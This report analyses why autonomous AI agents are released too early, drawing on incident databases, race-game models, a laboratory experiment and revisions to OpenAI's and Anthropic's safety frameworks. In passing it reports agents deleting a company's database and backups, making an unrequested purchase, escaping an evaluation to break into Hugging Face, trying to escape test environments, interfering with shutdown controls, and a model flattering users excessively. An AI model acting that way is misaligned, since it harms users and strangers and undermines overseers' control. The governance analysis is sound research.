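# Why autonomous AI tools are released too early: competition, overconfidence, disruption culture and missing standards

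## What the explanation claims and how it can be tested

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software or machines, with little or no human approval of each step. Agents write and run code, shop on the web and administer databases, and some have deleted their users' data or broken into other companies' computers. A common explanation of why companies release such systems too early is that four causes act together, each bringing the release forward. First, a company that waits loses customers and investors to rivals that release sooner. Second, its engineers poorly understand what they have built and think it safer than the evidence allows, so further testing looks like a formality. Third, they work in a culture that admires disruption and expects people to justify a delay but not a launch. Fourth, few standards have been written for AI, so nobody outside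 the company can name a test that the product has yet to pass.

Versions of this argument have circulated for as long as companies have marketed agents to the public. Joshi (2025), in *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers*, wrote that companies were deploying agents faster than developers could answer critical questions about them, with billions of dollars at stake and no settled rule on who pays when an agent does harm. Nineteen months later, Wray (2026) made much the same complaint in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, quotes Mark Walker of the firm T4i as saying that the race between companies and countries makes common safeguards difficult to achieve. All three sources discuss competition and weak rules, but they cover overconfidence only in part and hardly mention the culture of disruption.

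### Terms

Autonomous AI tools are also called agents. In Joshi's example, a chatbot suggests flight routes, while an agent finds the cheapest flight, books it, fills in the passport details and emails the boarding pass. Agents also make different kinds of mistakes. OpenAI's agent Operator reportedly bought a dozen eggs for $31 when its user had only asked where to find the cheapest ones nearby.

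A developer is an organisation that builds an AI model or agent, and a deployer is one that uses an agent made by someone else in its own operations. One accident can involve several of them. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inside the coding tool Cursor. Anthropic and Cursor's maker are developers, PocketOS is the deployer, and each could have been hasty in a different way. Anthropic might have released the model too early, Cursor's maker might have built in too few checks, or PocketOS might have given the agent more access than the job needed.

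Deployment means giving an agent real tasks and real access, whether for customers or inside the developer's own company. A test in a sealed environment does not count as deployment unless the agent gets out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*.

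Deployment is rushed when an organisation releases a tool before doing safety work that it could have done and that a careful organisation would have waited for. A company did not rush if no available test would have revealed the danger, however bad the result. It also did not rush if it skipped a test that a careful company would have skipped because the danger was too small to justify the effort.

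A release can fail without having been rushed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a chat model, and the new version flattered users excessively. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites OpenAI's diagnosis that several changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem in combination. If that diagnosis is complete, and no reasonable test of the combination would have revealed the flattery, then the release failed but was not rushed. If testers had noticed the flattery and OpenAI had shipped the update anyway, the same failure would be a case of rushed deployment. Because the outcome is the same in both cases, only a record of what happened before the release can distinguish them.

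### Three readings of "jointly"

The simplest reading is that the effects of the causes add together. Competition shortens testing by some weeks and overconfidence shortens it by some more, so a reform that removes one cause would restore the time lost to that cause without changing the effects of the others.

A much stronger claim is that each of the four causes is necessary, so removing any one would prevent early release. A binding standard would then be enough by itself, even if companies still competed fiercely and were overconfident about their products. An agreement among the leading companies to stop racing each other would also be enough, even without a standard.

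The remaining reading is that one cause, usually competition, produces the others. Investors back founders who sound certain, companies under pressure start to praise the speed they need to compete, and the same companies resist rules that would slow them down. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) make part of this argument in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They write that when precaution puts a developer at a disadvantage, the developer also has a motive to press governments for weaker regulation or to offer self-regulation instead. If that is right, a campaign for standards that does nothing about competition will meet opposition from developers under competitive pressure.

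Evidence can distinguish the three readings. One well-documented rushed release by a company with no close rival would refute the claim that every cause is necessary, but not the additive reading. If competition produces the other causes, overconfidence and impatience with rules should be weaker in organisations without rivals, such as a monopoly or a state laboratory, and should grow after a race begins. A culture of disruption that existed before the race cannot be a product of it, though competition may have sustained it. Joshi and Wray do not say which reading they intend, and their remedies (more disclosure, shared standards, independent testing) would help under all three, though by very different amounts.

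### A test for each cause

For each of the four causes there is at least one observation that would support it and one that would tell against it.

| Cause | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | A developer cuts planned testing when a rival is about to launch, and keeps to its plan when none is. | Developers without close rivals skip the same tests just as often. |
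| Overconfidence | Before the release, staff record a belief in its safety that their own test results do not support. | The records show that they knew of the danger that later did the harm. |
| Culture of disruption | Of two companies with the same rivals and the same rules, the one that prizes speed does less safety work before release. | Companies with a cautious culture release equally early under the same pressure. |
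| Missing standards | Once a standard binds them, developers do safety work that they used to skip, while developers outside its reach go on skipping it. | Developers already under a binding standard release as early as the rest. |

Competition and overconfidence are hard to combine as explanations of a single case. The usual argument from competition is that the developer sees the danger but accepts the risk because it expects to lose more by waiting. Overconfidence means believing a system to be safer or better understood than the available evidence supports, so an overconfident developer underestimates the danger. For one person deciding about one danger, evidence of knowingly accepting the risk is therefore evidence against overconfidence, unless the pressure to ship has shaped what that person was willing to believe. The same conflict need not hold across a company, where an engineer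 may know of a danger that the chief executive does not.

Many developers would defend early release as iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and finding and fixing problems through use. They see an early, limited release as safety work in itself. The test for culture has to allow for this defence. If they are right about a particular product, its early release was not rushed, and the culture behind it deserves some credit.

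Missing standards also make it harder to tell whether a release was rushed, because the definition of rushed deployment depends on what a careful organisation would have waited for. Where a detailed standard exists, an investigator can look up much of the answer. Most agents have no such standard, so investigators have to use their own judgement, and two fair-minded people may reach different conclusions.

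### What the incident counts measure

Wray calls the evidence hard to dismiss and cites Stanford University's annual AI Index report, which lists 233 documented AI incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a 55% rise. These figures cover all kinds of AI, however, and counts limited to agent incidents range from 30 to tens of thousands.

The lowest figure comes from the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, which according to ITWeb holds 30 incidents since 2022, including file deletions, cyber intrusions, financial transactions and agents interfering with shutdown controls. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, published in May 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, lists 44. The security company Manifold has a ledger of 59, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues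 487 records, and the corpus behind *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) holds 695. According to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on unnamed sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes.

Much of the difference between the counts comes from what each compiler includes. METR includes only cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intention, so it excludes accidents, however destructive. Kumar and colleagues include weaknesses that researchers have only demonstrated, and just 184 of their 487 records involve actual harm to someone. The count of 695 comes from two general databases with 3,754 records in total. Its compilers searched them for the names of 98 agent products and the tag "agentic", then screened the results. None of this work used an agreed definition. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident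 May Have No Hacker* reports that three US agencies defined a "control incident" in voluntary guidance in October 2026. They defined it as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or its oversight, without direction from an operator or an attacker.

The sources also use different units of counting. Mills writes that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, and ITWeb describes the same disclosure as 53 cases. Kumar and colleagues would count a campaign with many such items as one record. Merging duplicates alone reduced their 602 candidates to 487.

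Incident counts also depend on who finds and reports the incidents. The AI Incident Database, one of the two general databases behind the figure of 695, relies on submissions from the public and from experts, as MIT notes in its own tracker. Of METR's 44 incidents, 18 come from METR's own tests, chosen as the most interesting from a larger number, and 2 come from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents. Of these, 21, or nearly half the full list, come from Anthropic's system cards, which are reports a developer publishes about the testing of a model. A rival that published less would look better on the list, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

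The figure in Mills's report combines real use with internal testing, including tests in which staff try to make a model misbehave, and most of the episodes caused no known harm. Developers run hundreds of thousands of tests, and a 5% failure rate over 400,000 runs would yield 20,000 "incidents". Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of one experiment, which the company had designed so that the task had no other solution. The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs in July 2026, but it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. Because of these test conditions, neither figure measures how often a product on sale fails.

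Even a complete catalogue of incidents would not show that companies rush releases, partly because it would not count the agents that worked without incident. Kumar and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their registry cannot be used to estimate failure rates or causal effects. If the use of AI more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, incidents could have risen from 233 to 362 even though systems failed less often.

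The larger obstacle is that incident reports start from the failure, while whether a release was rushed depends on an earlier decision. To call the release behind the PocketOS accident rushed, one would need to know which tests the companies had planned, which they ran, who objected and why they chose the date. Public reports seldom establish even the technical cause. Ezell and colleagues point out that voluntary databases usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. Manifold found the root cause fully disclosed in 24% of its 59 incidents, and the exact model and version in 12%. METR has called for independent investigations with far deeper access, but the questions The Decoder lists concern the agent's conduct, its training and the safeguards around it, not the timing of the company's decision. No catalogue includes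 rushed releases that happened to go well.

### What the experts were asked

Expert opinion supplies much of the evidence that the incident counts cannot. Saeri and colleagues collected it using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The team recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, participants spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, looking five years ahead. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Participants also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was most responsible for dealing with it.

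"Competitive dynamics" tied with two other risks for the highest mean severity, 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance (95% interval: 12.0% to 21.6%) that it would lead to catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. With practical, affordable countermeasures, their estimate fell to 7%.

The survey describes these numbers as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Saeri and colleagues concede that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their peers. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. Participants rated severity only for risks within their own expertise. When the whole panel chose its three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

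The wording of the question matters more for the four-cause explanation than the make-up of the panel. Saeri and colleagues described competitive dynamics to the experts as a race in which rapid development and deployment increase "the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". The link from competition to unsafe release was part of this description, and the experts estimated how much damage would follow. Governance failure, a broader category than missing standards, was another of the 24 risks and received a similar rating. Developers' overconfidence and the culture of disruption were not listed as separate risks, so the panel did not rate them.

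## How competition can make an unsafe release pay

### One company without a rival

A company has an agent ready to sell and is deciding whether to test it for another month. Waiting costs the company B, the gain from releasing a month earlier. In return, the month of testing lowers the probability of a serious accident by Δp. If an accident would cause a total loss of L, and the company would bear a share k of that loss in compensation, repairs and lost customers, then waiting saves the company Δp × L × k on average. A company that cares only about expected profit releases now if

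B > Δp × L × k

In a hypothetical case, releasing a tool a month earlier is worth $50 million to the company. Spending that month on testing would cut the probability of an accident by 1 percentage point. An accident would cost $20 billion in total, and the company would bear 10% of it. Testing would therefore prevent an expected loss of $200 million, but only $20 million of that would fall on the company. The company releases early because waiting would mean giving up $50 million to save $20 million. Waiting would be better for society as a whole because it would save $200 million.

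The other $180 million falls on the company's customers and on strangers. Customers who knew of the danger could demand a lower price, which would pass some of the loss back to the company. Strangers can't do this, so the harm to them is an external cost. With these numbers, the company would wait only if it bore more than $50 million of the $200 million loss, or a quarter.

The calculation for society leaves out what users gain from having the agent a month sooner. If users gained more than $150 million, on top of the company's own $50 million, early release would be better for society as a whole, and a careful company would also release early.

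In these terms, competition mainly raises B, and overconfidence lowers the company's estimate of Δp. A binding standard can raise k or forbid the release. The company in the example has no rival and still releases too early, so in theory a rushed release does not require competition.

### Two companies

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that two companies have similar agents ready. If one releases a month before the other, it takes $50 million of profit from its rival. If they release together, they split the market evenly. A company that skips the month of testing still bears an expected accident loss of $20 million. The table shows one company's result in each case, relative to its result if both wait.

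| | The rival waits | The rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| The company waits | 0 | −$50 million |
| The company releases now | +$30 million | −$20 million |

Whatever the rival does, the company is $30 million better off releasing now. The rival reasons in the same way, so both release, and each ends up $20 million worse off than if both had waited. The company without a rival was content with its early release, but these two would both prefer that neither had rushed, and neither can bring that about alone.

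*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that AI companies face what economists call a collective action problem if they would rather build safer systems but gain a lot from being first. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. OpenAI wrote in its summary that many companies believe it is too risky to hold back a product until it is safe, because a competitor might beat them to market.

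An agreement to wait would leave both companies better off and would also protect strangers. But it may conflict with antitrust law, which exists partly to stop competitors from jointly restricting output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust case, even if unfounded, can deter companies from cooperating on safety. Felstead notes that Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what kinds of cooperation they would permit.

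### A race for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known race model, a mathematical model in which competitors trade safety for speed to win a prize. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can gain more by reducing safety than by having higher capability.

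A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 no matter who causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose there are two teams, neither knows anyone's capability (not even its own), and both choose safety s. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance at

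s = μ/(2e)

If μ is at least 2e, both teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, they choose a safety level of s = 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With n teams, the formula becomes s = μ/(ne).

When each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams are more careful. With two teams, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to the maximum of 1.

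When every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest always wins, but it has to keep its safety level low enough that the runner-up will not undercut it. Suppose the leader has safety level s and is ahead in capability by d. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety level to just below s − d, so winning would be worth about s − d to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = d/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time.

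The following probabilities of disaster come from putting μ = 2 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

At this value of μ, a race among five teams is more dangerous than a race between two. When no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, this is because a team that wins only a fifth of the time loses less by making its own victory riskier. Lower enmity makes the race safer or leaves it equally safe, because each team minds losing to a rival less.

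Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information about capabilities can raise the risk. A team that does not know it is weak has no special reason to gamble, while a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. This result and the finding that more teams increase the danger do not always hold. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when all capabilities are public. When capabilities are private and μ is large, extra teams reduce the danger. At μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the strongest of five is seldom weak.

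These percentages depend on the model's assumptions about scores and prizes, so they don't estimate the danger of a real product. The model is more useful for separating the effect of rivalry from the effect of external costs. The company in the first example rushed because it bore only a tenth of the loss. In the race, every team suffers the disaster in full, including the team that causes it, but at high enmity they still skimp on safety because losing to a rival is nearly as bad. If the disaster were worse for them, they would take more care, because a rival's victory would matter less by comparison. This has the same effect in the formulas as lower enmity.

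*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022 draft; final version in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2024) challenges two assumptions of the model. The first is that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery and colleagues study two competitors and add luck. They find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are close to decisive. With more luck, public information is often safer, because competitors who learn that they are far apart stop racing so hard. The second assumption is that only the winner's AI can do harm. If the loser's precautions matter too, the danger grows in most cases, because weaker competitors cut more corners and each can rely on the other's care. Enmity between competitors remains dangerous in all these cases.

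Both changes bring the model closer to the market for AI agents, but they have opposite effects on risk. A company that releases second can still win customers, which lowers the reward for a small lead. However, its agent is also in use and can cause accidents.

### When safe developers survive

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds the money that developers earn during the race, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out. The race lasts for many rounds. In each round, two developers share the income from their existing products. The first to finish the race takes a much larger prize. A developer that works safely pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1. One that works unsafely avoids this cost, moves at a higher speed v and takes a larger share of the income. But it runs a risk p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. An inspector may also catch it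 in any round, and it then earns nothing for that round.

Each developer works safely in every round, works unsafely in every round, or starts safely and then copies what the other developer did in the previous round. Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to imitate those who earn more, and calculate which of these three strategies prevail in the long run in a population of 100 developers.

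If the finish is close, the prize outweighs the income and two thresholds decide the outcome. Two safe developers each expect half the prize. Two unsafe ones also expect half each, but they reach it v times as fast and keep it only with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for both of them if 1 > v(1 − p), which means

p > 1 − 1/v

Imitation sets a harder test, because a safe developer may also meet an unsafe one. It then wins nothing, while the unsafe one takes the whole prize. Safety spreads only if the half prize that a safe developer earns against another safe one exceeds what an unsafe developer earns against both kinds, which is (1 − p)(v + v/2). That gives

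p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, developers choose safety without any regulation when the risk of a setback is above 78%. Below 33%, they choose speed and are better off for it. In between, all of them would be better off if everyone worked safely, but unsafe work spreads anyway. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that regulation helps only there. With more than two teams, the dilemma zone widens and the range in which developers choose safety without regulation disappears, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins.

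If the finish is far away, the income matters more than the prize. Speed is then not worth the risk of a setback that wipes out many rounds of income, so safe strategies prevail unless both the risk of a setback and the chance of being caught are small. Han and colleagues also find a range in which developers are more cautious than is good for them, and suggest that regulators encourage risk-taking there.

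That suggestion depends on measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff. The short-race results also hold when a setback hits the other developers in the race, but a setback hurts no one outside the race in either version. If accidents also harmed customers or strangers, unsafe work would be worth less to society than these calculations imply, and the argument for encouraging it would be weaker.

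Companies that sell agents earn income from each release, as in the long race. Whether they act as if they are in one depends on how they believe it will end. In the 2020 published version of *To Regulate or Not*, the same researchers point out that believing in a race can create one, whether or not the belief was true at the start. A company that expects one release to settle the market for good has a reason to cut corners on safety, even if no such release is coming.

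### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants recruited online played a race of this kind for money. Each player was asked to act for a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

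The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. Only a winner or a player who tied could then suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. Each pair played under a maximum setback probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, and a player's own probability was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe.

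Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict their Unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choices in the gambling task did not reliably predict how they played in the race.

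The game's rules may partly explain why the higher risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also plays Safe throughout ties and earns 59 points. Playing Unsafe once wins the whole prize and raises expected earnings to about 103 points when the maximum risk is 60%, and to 99 when it is 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% condition after seeing the first results, because a revised version of their model predicted a clearer contrast at low risk. Participants in this condition chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from each of the other two groups was just statistically significant (p = 0.049 after correction for multiple comparisons), but not in regressions that controlled for participants' characteristics.

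The paper's main claims rest on these regressions, which cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The regressions are exploratory, meaning the researchers chose them after seeing the data, which makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for a real one. The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high in a simple version of the analysis. In the kind of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others overall, the effect is smaller and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

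The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence that this leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker. The link is significant in only one of the four main regressions that include race position, and only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. Each step behind then raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third (p = 0.048). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate points the other way, and players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Players who opened the race with an Unsafe move tended to choose Unsafe more often later.

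A laboratory game can show how people respond to incentives when everything else stays fixed. In this game, many participants risked their own earnings, and the screen showed them the updated risk every round. Their Unsafe moves were therefore mostly risks they knowingly accepted, with little room for the overconfidence that complicates real cases. The game also suggests that recklessness can spread from one competitor to another. Fernández Domingos and Han say that earlier experiments with contests point in a similar direction: people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the reward, though the effect varies with the rules and the players.

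The experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less safe, because it had no comparison group that played without a rival. Some of the Unsafe moves may have had nothing to do with the race, since two Unsafe players earned twice as much per round as two Safe ones.

Applying the results to companies requires further assumptions. The participants were individuals playing for a bonus of at most £5, while a company has a board, lawyers, a reputation and staff who may refuse to cooperate. An accident in the game hurt only the player who caused it, so the game leaves out harm to others. Most importantly, the researchers decided in advance how much an Unsafe move would pay. Evidence from the industry is needed to show whether skipping a safety test is nearly as profitable for an AI company.

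### When competition rewards safety

Competition does not always make unsafe products pay. In a talk, *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, Askell argues that customers, liability law and regulation usually give companies in other private markets enough reason to be careful. Competition pushes companies towards unsafe products when these incentives are too weak.

Companies can profit from safety because customers who prefer safe products pay less for dangerous ones or refuse to buy them, and because an accident can damage a company's reputation, lead to a lawsuit or bring years of stricter regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time has reason to consider all of this. According to Askell and colleagues, companies in a well-functioning market where everyone knows the risks would spend the right amount on safety.

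Rivals can strengthen the effect, because customers can leave a competitive company after an accident, while those of a monopoly have nowhere else to go. In the release inequality, competition therefore raises k as well as B. If the threat of losing customers raises the company's share of the loss in the invented example from 10% to 30%, its expected loss from skipping the tests rises from $20 million to $60 million. That is more than the $50 million it gains by releasing early, so it waits. With two companies, the same change makes waiting the better choice for each, whatever the other does. The effect of competition on safety therefore depends on whether it raises the gain from releasing early more than it raises the company's loss from an accident.

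A company loses more from an accident only if customers can tell which products are dangerous, and buyers of AI agents often cannot. Customers also care more about harm to themselves than about harm to strangers. Askell and colleagues cite Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. Unless the law makes a company pay for harm to strangers, the company has too little reason to prevent it. Askell and colleagues also cite facial recognition, where safeguards against misuse may cost a company more than they earn. Microsoft asked for regulation requiring all companies to invest in these safeguards.

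Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, although they do not think this is true. Employees and managers also care about how their products affect people, which nearly always pushes towards more safety. The assumption therefore describes something close to a worst case. They warn that it can be self-fulfilling, because companies that expect their rivals to care only about money may start to behave the same way.

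The reward for being early can also be small. A company that enters a market late can learn from the pioneer's research and from how the pioneer's customers reacted, and it knows better what regulators will demand. Some economists argue that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If that held for AI agents, delaying a release by a month would cost a company little and might even raise its profits. Askell and colleagues accept that being first may bring little advantage in AI, and present their argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic possibilities.

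Economic research suggests that competition does not always speed up innovation, so a new competitor may not make the race faster. Fernández Domingos and Han review models of patent races in which competition makes companies invent sooner and enter markets earlier. They also cite work that found an inverted U, in which competition encourages innovation up to a point and then weakens the incentive to innovate. These findings are less informative about safety, because a company that spends less on research may also cut its testing.

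A company's incentive to release early also depends on the size of its lead. AI development may be a race with no finishing line, in which companies continually try to stay ahead. Askell and colleagues cite research on such races which suggests that the further ahead a leader is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. A company well in front can spend a month on testing and still be first, while one whose rival is a week behind cannot. If competition causes early releases, leading companies should therefore cut the most corners when their products are nearly equal.

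## What AI companies did under competitive pressure

The strongest evidence that AI companies cut back on safety because of their rivals is a decision that a company publicly attributed to competition. A company's description of its own incentives is weaker evidence, because a company can feel pressure without giving in to it. Unnamed staff and testers sometimes describe what happened, but outsiders cannot check their accounts. Timing alone is the weakest evidence, since a company that launches a model a week after its rival may have chosen the date months earlier.

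The reason a company gives publicly for loosening a safety rule may not be the real one. Executives have to explain the change, and blaming rivals is less embarrassing than admitting that the rule was too expensive or too hard to follow.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) deals with harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The three capabilities it covers are helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. If a model could significantly increase one of these dangers, OpenAI rates its capability as High and promises not to release it without adequate safeguards.

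The promise has an exception. If another developer releases a system rated High, or Critical, the more dangerous level, without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support this.

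OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's careless release could make the world more dangerous and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that danger. For example, if OpenAI's model refuses to help a criminal with a cyberattack, the criminal can use the rival's unprotected model instead, so the refusal prevents less harm. In the race models, a company cuts corners because it gains more by being early, whereas OpenAI argues that it may cut back on precautions because they achieve less.

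The argument works only where one model can replace another, as when criminals can choose their tools. It does not apply to accidents, because an OpenAI agent that breaks out of its limits does the same damage whether or not a rival's agent has done so. The framework covers both misuse by people and harm by a model acting on its own, and OpenAI did not restrict the exception to misuse.

OpenAI says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". This sets a low minimum, since a company with weak safeguards is still more protective than a rival with none. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

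Rivals also affect OpenAI's routine decisions. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses whether the safeguards for a planned release are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The committee considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI does not promise to announce when this has affected a decision.

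Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the exception as soon as it appeared. The exception is good evidence that OpenAI was prepared to lower its safeguards because of a rival, but adopting it did not in itself lower any. The same day, OpenAI also removed persuasion, such as the use of AI to spread political disinformation, from the dangers covered by the framework, but it did not cite competition as the reason. It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm.

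### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Ten months later Anthropic made a larger change and gave competition as the main reason. In the first version of its safety framework, published in September 2023, it had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that promise.

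Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem", the same term that Askell and colleagues used in 2019. The overall risk depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

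Anthropic was blunter in a statement to Business Insider, which cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive also told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. On this account, competition and missing standards acted together, because the pledge put Anthropic at a disadvantage against its rivals and no rule required them to make a similar one.

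Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations involving "highly capable" models. For now, it defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic does not list the situation in the last row of the table, but it follows from the other three rows.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. | It will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
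| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. | It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. | It will make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but will not necessarily delay. |
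| The race is close, and at least one competitor cannot show that it has contained the risk. | It makes no promise to delay. |

The missing promise would cover a close race, where Armstrong and colleagues expect a leader that can see its rivals' capabilities to cut safety most. Anthropic's existing promises apply only when there is clear or strong evidence, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

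Some of Anthropic's protections do not depend on what its rivals do. The company says it will maintain or improve its existing safeguards against helping people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, and will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy need to approve it.

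It is hard to say how much of the change was due to competition, because Anthropic had already loosened promises without citing rivals. In October 2024 it extended the interval between its comprehensive risk assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Claude Opus 4 without meeting a 2023 commitment. Anthropic had promised to define the next level of safeguards, including the tests that would warn when it was needed, before reaching the level that Opus 4 required. The company replied that a later policy had replaced the 2023 one and that it had defined the capabilities that would require the next level, though Obsolete noted that the detailed warning tests were still missing.

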